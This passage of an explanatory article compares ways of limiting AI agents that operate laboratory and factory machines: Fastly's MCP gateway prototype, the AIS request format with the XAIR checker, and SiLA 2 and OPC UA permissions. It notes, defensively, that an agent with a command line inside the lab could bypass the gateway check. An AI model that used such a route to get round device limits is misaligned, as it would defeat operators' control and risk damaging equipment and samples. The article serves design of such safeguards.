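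Fastly built an experimental prototype soon after Anthropic's announcement, while the specification was still unpublished. Fastly wants to sell the network the prototype runs on, and it has published no test results.

The prototype extends an MCP server that runs on Fastly's computers, between the agent and the laboratory. That server already checks the agent's login, what the login permits, and whether each call's arguments have the right form. Fastly made it also check each call against the device's declared limits, such as a maximum temperature, before forwarding it. The quotas that prevent an agent from wearing out a device apply at the same point. Every decision goes into a log, with a disguised identity and a number that links related entries.

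The check on what a login permits could let a laboratory give two agents different tools, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe. But the prototype covers only the MCP route. An agent with a command line inside the laboratory could bypass the prototype unless the driver refused requests from any other source. The log also leaves out the raw arguments to protect private data. Someone investigating an overheated sample might learn which agent wrote to the heater but not what temperature it requested, so a laboratory would want to record physical values separately.

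A remote server also checks a request some time before the device acts on it. Someone could open the instrument's door in between.

### Requests that state what they assume

D'Agati and colleagues used conveyor experiments to study this problem, in which a check is out of date by the time the action happens. Their solution combines a request format, the Action Intent Schema (AIS), with a program called XAIR that checks each request just before releasing it to the machine.

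An ordinary command to restart a conveyor contains little more than "restart". In AIS, the request also carries:

- how long the decision stays valid, for example two seconds
- the conditions it relies on, for example that no operator has paused the line and that the factory is still making the same product
- the version of the factory's state on which the agent based its decision

After adding any conditions the operator requires, XAIR can release the request in one of three ways. It can recheck the conditions and send the command immediately. It can check the conditions and record its approval in the factory's state database in a single step, so the database cannot change between the check and the approval. Or it can send the version number with the command and leave the final check to the machine's controller.

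Only the third of these methods detected every pause in the conveyor experiments. The database method can miss a pause because it checks a copy of the conveyor's state, which takes time to update after an operator pauses the conveyor. D'Agati and colleagues also classify checks at a gateway, where Fastly's prototype sits, as checks on a copy.

They also compared three rules for when the version number should change: with any change in the factory, with any change in the readings the request depends on, or only when one of the request's conditions becomes true or false. For an incubator that must stay between 36 and 38°C, a drift from 36.9 to 37.0 would block a request under the first two rules but not the third. Only the third avoided false refusals when those readings changed continuously, but its load on the database grows with the number of conditions.

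XAIR checked 148 to 168 requests a second, or about one every 6 to 7 milliseconds, on one core of a small embedded board. That is fast enough for an agent that takes a second to write a request. The machine's own controller still handles faster work, such as stopping a motor within 50 milliseconds.

The tests used emulated and physical set-ups. Their data and code are public, so they are easier to check than the MHS trials. But XAIR probably wouldn't have helped at Genentech unless someone had thought to declare "no bubbles in the well" as a condition and had a sensor to detect them.

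### Who may call which operation

Laboratories and factories had standards for describing and operating machines long before MHS. SiLA 2, for laboratory instruments, dates from 2018. OPC UA is the main equivalent in factories, and it gained an extension for laboratory equipment, LADS, in January 2024. SiLA 2 and OPC UA both let a program discover a device and learn which operations it offers.

SiLA 2 groups a device's commands and readings into features. An instrument can include a login service, where a program requests access to specific features and receives a token that expires. An agent could get a token for the feature that reads a plate but not for the one that moves it. If one feature covers both, the instrument's maker would have to split it or add a finer permission check.

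OPC UA can restrict access more precisely because it represents each reading, setting and operation separately, and a server can set which roles may read, write or call each one. If the pump board had an OPC UA server, the developer could let the agent's role read the moisture and call `runPump`, but not access the heater. These permissions are also optional, and a server that gives anonymous users full rights would not restrict the agent.

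A SiLA 2 description can give a range and unit for a parameter, and an optional lock lets one program reserve a device. The developers of a rival protocol, cited in *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory*, therefore seem too harsh when they argue that SiLA 2 can't express physical safety limits or reserve an instrument for one user. Their criticism that it wasn't designed for agents is fairer, because both older standards mostly serve programs that choose from steps someone wrote in advance, whereas an agent may combine permitted operations in ways nobody planned.

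| System | Who may call which operation | Limits on values | Check that the situation still fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHS | Not explained publicly | Limits the device declares | Some equipment faults, in one trial |
| Fastly's prototype | Depends on the agent's login | The device's declared limits, plus a quota | None described |
| AIS and XAIR | Needs a separate check | Only as part of a declared condition | Yes, most reliably in the controller |
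| SiLA 2 | Optional login for chosen features | The description can include ranges | Left to the device |
| OPC UA | Optional permissions for each reading, setting and operation | Left to the device | Left to the device |

A laboratory could combine these systems by letting an agent learn about an instrument from its MHS description, then send requests through an OPC UA server that checks the agent's role. The server would identify an agent only by the account it connects with, so each agent would need its own account.
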